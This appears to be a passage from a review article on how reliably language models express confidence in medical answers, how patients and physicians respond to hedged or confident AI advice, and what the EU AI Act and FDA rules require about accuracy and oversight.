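The calibration figures for token probabilities look better than they should. The probability of "Yes" was between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. Since 43% of the patients had sepsis, a constant estimate of about 33% was only 10 points too low. Without demographic details in the text, both models had an ECE of 0.07 for sepsis, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier that could tell patients apart. For heart failure, which only 11% of the patients had, the same constant was about 22 points too high.

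Stated probabilities were worse. For heart failure, their ECE was 0.59 for one model and 0.77 for the other. Since 11% of patients had the disease, an ECE of 0.77 implies that the second model's stated probabilities averaged about 88%.

Adding the patient's sex to the text reduced that error from 0.77 to 0.01. Sex can't supply that much information about heart failure, and the model's AUROC didn't improve by a similar amount. The small change in the prompt probably shifted the model from stating a very high probability for almost everyone to stating about 10% for almost everyone.

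A classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on the models' internal state did much better, and nearly matched the conventional classifier on sepsis. But the conventional classifier used the original numbers from the record, so a hospital would gain nothing by passing them through a language model first. Adding ethnicity to the text reduced the AUROC of one of the classifiers trained on internal state from 0.71 to 0.64 on sepsis.

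Gao and colleagues see the effects of demographic details as a sign of bias. The instability is worrying, but their experiment varied only the information in the text. It did not measure calibration separately by sex or ethnic group, so it can't show whether the models' confidence is less reliable for some patients than for others.

The models in this study are small or old, so a current model would probably do better. The comparison of open-ended cases from the same year found that confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it used written questions rather than hospital records, a limitation Gao and colleagues note in work of this kind. Whoever writes a case has already chosen which facts to include.

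### How doctors compare

Perfect calibration is an unfair standard for language models if doctors don't meet it either. Gao and colleagues report that clinicians often overestimate or underestimate pre-test probabilities, despite training on the subject. They cite a 2023 study by Rodman and colleagues that compared how well GPT-4 and clinicians estimated the probability of a diagnosis before and after testing. They report that GPT-4 showed some potential to improve on the clinicians' estimates for certain conditions but still performed poorly overall.

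Other comparisons measure accuracy rather than calibration. Gastroenterologists and trainees averaged 74.5% on the exam that Naderi and colleagues used, about the same as GPT-4o and less than o1-preview. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested GPT-6 Sol on 33 difficult cases for which readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had voted on the diagnosis. On average, 31% of the votes were correct, and the model's accuracy was 51 percentage points higher. The readers were volunteers of unknown expertise. Nobody asked how sure they were, and many may have known they were guessing.

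A script concordance test measures how people change their minds by describing a patient, asking for a hypothesis and then supplying new information. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports a US-led study in which language models often did worse than senior residents, and the researchers blamed overconfidence. The test doesn't measure calibration directly, but it is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question is, because doctors have to revise a diagnosis when new results come back.

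### Whether better models make the problem small

Misplaced confidence will arguably matter less as models improve, since a model that is rarely wrong can do little harm with it. The trend on ordinary exam questions supports this. GPT-6 Sol made about 54 errors per 1,000 on the ordinary questions in MetaMedQA, and GPT-5 made only 34 high-confidence errors per 1,000 questions on MedMCQA. Bentegeac and colleagues found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate models. Naderi and colleagues also saw improvement in newer models, and say that Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, found the same across 12 models and five specialties.

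Hard diagnostic cases weaken the argument but don't refute it. GPT-6 Sol was wrong on 176 DiagnosisArena cases per 1,000, and a 90% confidence threshold would let 63 of those errors through. That is too many for a hospital to act on the accepted answers without a doctor. Still, the threshold caught almost two thirds of the errors, compared with a quarter on MetaMedQA, so GPT-6 Sol's confidence partly reflected how difficult the diagnoses were.

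A stronger objection is that a model can learn more medicine, and score higher on exams, without learning to notice what a question leaves out. GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 95% of the ordinary MetaMedQA questions but also gave answers to more than 90% of the unanswerable ones. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 suggest that better prompts would help, and a developer could easily test this with GPT-6 Sol.

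The argument also depends on progress on exams carrying over to patients, which the published evidence can't yet confirm. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Studies of patient records, radiology reports and X-rays used models such as Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those of GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol used only multiple-choice questions. A hospital considering a current model would have to measure how reliable the model's confidence is on the hospital's own past cases, including some with an important result removed.

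## How people act on expressed confidence and what rules require

A hospital can check a model's confidence on its own cases, but the people shown that confidence may still ignore or misread it. Most users never see a probability. They judge an answer by how it is written, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### What the model's probabilities reveal and what users believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia questions. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with the model's answer and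 usually an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's probability.

The calibration gap is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the same comparison for AUROC.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
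| The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Users', with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Users', with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

People who read the ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. On trivia, the calibration gap was 0.02, but the discrimination gap was 0.19, the largest of the three.

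The choice of questions probably inflated the users' calibration errors. The researchers wanted questions at every level of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who had learned to expect 85% accuracy would look overconfident on this test. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROCs, though.

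Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, in three lengths. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may encourage the problem, since people tend to prefer longer explanations, but they did not test this.

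Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps for all three models. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, although UC Irvine's (2025) summary describes the two as linked. They then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so nobody in the experiment used a system that matched them. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at 65% confidence or below and "sure" above 75%.

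They chose those cut-offs for giving the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's users had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

The prompts had also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When told to explain why it was unsure, GPT-3.5 gave reasons to doubt the answer, and in one case recommended a different option. Steyvers and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. The improvement was similar, so it does not depend on new reasons for doubt.

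Judging the model's answers better did not help participants answer more accurately. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise accuracy either. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, as would many patients.

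### "I'm not sure, but..."

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

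One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct | Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
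| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a | n/a |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made people agree with the system less often, answer more questions correctly, and be less willing to use it. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

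When the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, first-person and impersonal wording differed significantly only in their effect on willingness to use the system. An impersonal hedge on a particular answer also reduced agreement with it from 84.7% to 70.9%, a larger drop than first-person hedges produced, so the results don't show that only first-person wording works.

The people without AI answers did best and took less time per question. This was partly because the AI system was wrong half the time, but its answers also replaced people's own internet searches. About 93% of the no-AI group's responses drew on such searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

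An exploratory analysis separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong:

| Type of hedge | System wrong: users correct without hedge | With hedge | System right: users correct without hedge | With hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | 43.6% | 52.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal | 32.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Hedges helped users reject wrong answers, but also led some of them to reject right ones. The balance was favourable here because the system was right only half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, and the effects had stayed the same, random impersonal hedges would have lowered users' accuracy on the hedged questions by about 9 percentage points:

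$$0.1 \times 15.2 - 0.9 \times 11.7 \approx -9.0$$

First-person hedges would have lowered it by about 2 points. An accurate system therefore needs to hedge mostly on its wrong answers, which requires the ability to tell them from its right ones. Many models lack that ability on medical questions.

The results give little support to the worry in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card that hedging makes users trust a model too much. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, users were right about 33% of the time, whether they had seen impersonal hedges in other answers or no hedges at all. Users who had seen first-person hedges in other answers were right 44% of the time, so those hedges may have made them more careful in general. The study covered only eight questions in one session, so it could not test whether people stop noticing hedges over months of use, which was OpenAI's other concern.

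### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also misleads doctors, even though they know more than the participants in these experiments. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

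Measuring how often doctors follow wrong advice requires knowing what they would have done without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial of an AI model that reads lung tissue images, recorded 120 readings in which the model's prediction was wrong. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them (78%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only the other 12 diagnoses were right without the model and wrong with it.

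*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a similar before-and-after comparison for written advice. The study was not randomized. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

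When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The outcome depended heavily on the citations. Each physician had rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's right answer after an initial error | Kept own right answer when the model was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
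| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

This complicates the GPT-4 report reviewers' request for sources that users can check. Citations helped physicians recognise right answers, but citations that seemed to support wrong answers also persuaded them. The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not assign the ratings at random. Physicians who already found the model's answer plausible may have been more likely to think the source supported it, so the table can't show how much the citations themselves changed physicians' minds.

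How often people follow wrong advice seems to vary with the task and the reader. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on any AI advice.

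Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

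Doctors may not notice when a system gets worse, either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the AI became less reliable during the experiment. Only 12.5% of the 48 participants mentioned this unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. Their average trust still fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have reacted to the errors without recognising the trend.

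Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from biased AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model rarely improved their own answers, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help.

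A confidence signal might work better than an explanation because it can be low when the advice is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes closest to testing this with doctors and a recent model. The trial randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention combines information about the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

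Physicians see the confidence signal and the baseline accuracy figure together, so the design can't separate their effects. This matters to a hospital because it can print an average accuracy on a card, but it needs a model with good discrimination to colour each case correctly. The experiment also fixes the number of errors at three in six, far more than a doctor would expect from a recent model on ordinary cases. Doctors may find a warning harder to heed when the previous fifty answers were right.

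*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized evidence also comes from written cases. A doctor with a patient in the room has less time to check a source but can ask another question or order a test.

### Numbers, words or no answer

The main argument for showing confidence as a number is that someone can check it. If a developer displays "80%", a hospital can count how often such answers are right, and a doctor can weigh the figure against the harm an error would do. Kim and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which displaying a system's numerical confidence helped people classify text and answer questions better.

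But Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical estimates. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model's calibration is good on average. The paper offers no data on this, but the concern is reasonable. A figure of 83% looks specific to the patient's case, but the model may give 83% to nearly everything.

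Words are more familiar, and the results from Steyvers and colleagues show that people respond to them in the right direction. They are also less exact than they seem. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on its opening phrase:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
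| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean much the same thing, but the rates at which people relied on answers with these phrases differed by 32 percentage points. A developer who lets a model choose its own phrases therefore has little control over how much people will trust its answers. Using a small fixed set of phrases, each tied to a measured range of accuracy, would avoid most of this problem. Showing the range beside the phrase would also let readers see what "fairly sure" is supposed to mean.

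Withholding doubtful answers avoids the problem of interpretation. It makes most sense when a user has somewhere better to turn, and the figures from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of when that is. On questions the system got right, 77.9% of the answers from people without AI were correct, compared with 89.2% from people who saw a first-person hedge. On questions it got wrong, the figures were 64.7% and 52.0%. If the system's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, showing it with the hedge beats withholding it when

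$$0.892p + 0.520(1-p) > 0.779p + 0.647(1-p)$$

which means $p$ must be above about 53%. For an answer without a hedge, the same calculation gives about 75%. These cut-offs apply only to people answering yes-or-no questions with a search engine at hand, and they treat all errors as equally bad. They do suggest that a hedge can make it worth showing an answer that would do harm if the system stated it plainly.

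Withholding also discards good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers, or at least 38 of the 75 in every 100. A hospital can pass those questions to a doctor, with the drawbacks of referral discussed earlier, but a patient at home may get no help.

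The choice between giving a doubtful answer and withholding it depends on whether the reader can check it. A doctor who can examine the patient can use a doubtful suggestion if the model shows its confidence and someone has tested how reliable that confidence is. The case for withholding is stronger when a patient asks about a dose and has no practical way to check the answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

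Gallifant and colleagues asked for standards of confidence before anyone uses language models in high-risk settings. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the nearest thing to such a standard in binding law, though it covers accuracy rather than confidence. Three of its articles on high-risk systems matter here:

- Article 13 requires instructions that help the deployer, such as a hospital, interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it.
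- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and tells providers to declare that level, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions.

None of these three provisions of the Act requires a calibrated confidence for each answer. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by stating that its system was right on 80% of test cases. A doctor would learn no more from that than from a confidence of 80% attached to every answer. A provider could also choose to report ECE or AUROC as a relevant metric, and a regulator might decide that some systems must display confidence so that hospitals can interpret their output.

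Article 14 also sets a lower standard in its final text than in the draft, which Kim and colleagues described as explicitly requiring developers to create and evaluate ways of preventing overreliance. The final text requires only that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of the tendency to overrely on it. The physicians in the GPT-4o trial did worse when the advice was wrong, even though they had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

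These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act as adopted included medical devices that need an outside assessment in this second group. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally become a high-risk system just because a patient asks it a medical question.

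### What the FDA requires and recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Many such devices need its authorisation before sale, and the law requires labelling with adequate directions for use. These rules contain no general requirement to show a calibrated confidence with each output, but the FDA can ask for evidence about a confidence score when a device includes one.

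The FDA's more detailed advice on AI is guidance, which device makers don't have to follow if they can meet the legal requirements another way. Its 2024 transparency principles, written with the Canadian and British regulators, encourage makers to tell users about a device's performance and known limitations. A draft guidance from January 2025 covers what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit to the FDA and explain to users.

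Uncertainty in documents of this kind often refers to a measured average rather than to confidence in a particular answer. Suppose a maker tests a device on 400 patients and reports 90% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. The interval shows how precisely the maker measured the average, but a doctor can't use it to tell which patients are among the 10% that the device gets wrong.

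The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. This safeguard depends on the review catching errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians looked at the sources and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one.

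Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted the standard that the GPT-4 report's reviewers asked for. Kim and colleagues advise regulators not to impose blanket requirements on how systems express uncertainty until more research has been done. Their results support this advice, since a rule that made an accurate system hedge at random would lead people to reject right answers. But the objection applies mainly to rules about wording. A regulator could leave the wording to developers and still require them to publish how well calibrated any displayed confidence is and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, measured on cases like those the system will handle. It could also require them to publish a test of how the system's intended users respond when it is wrong.
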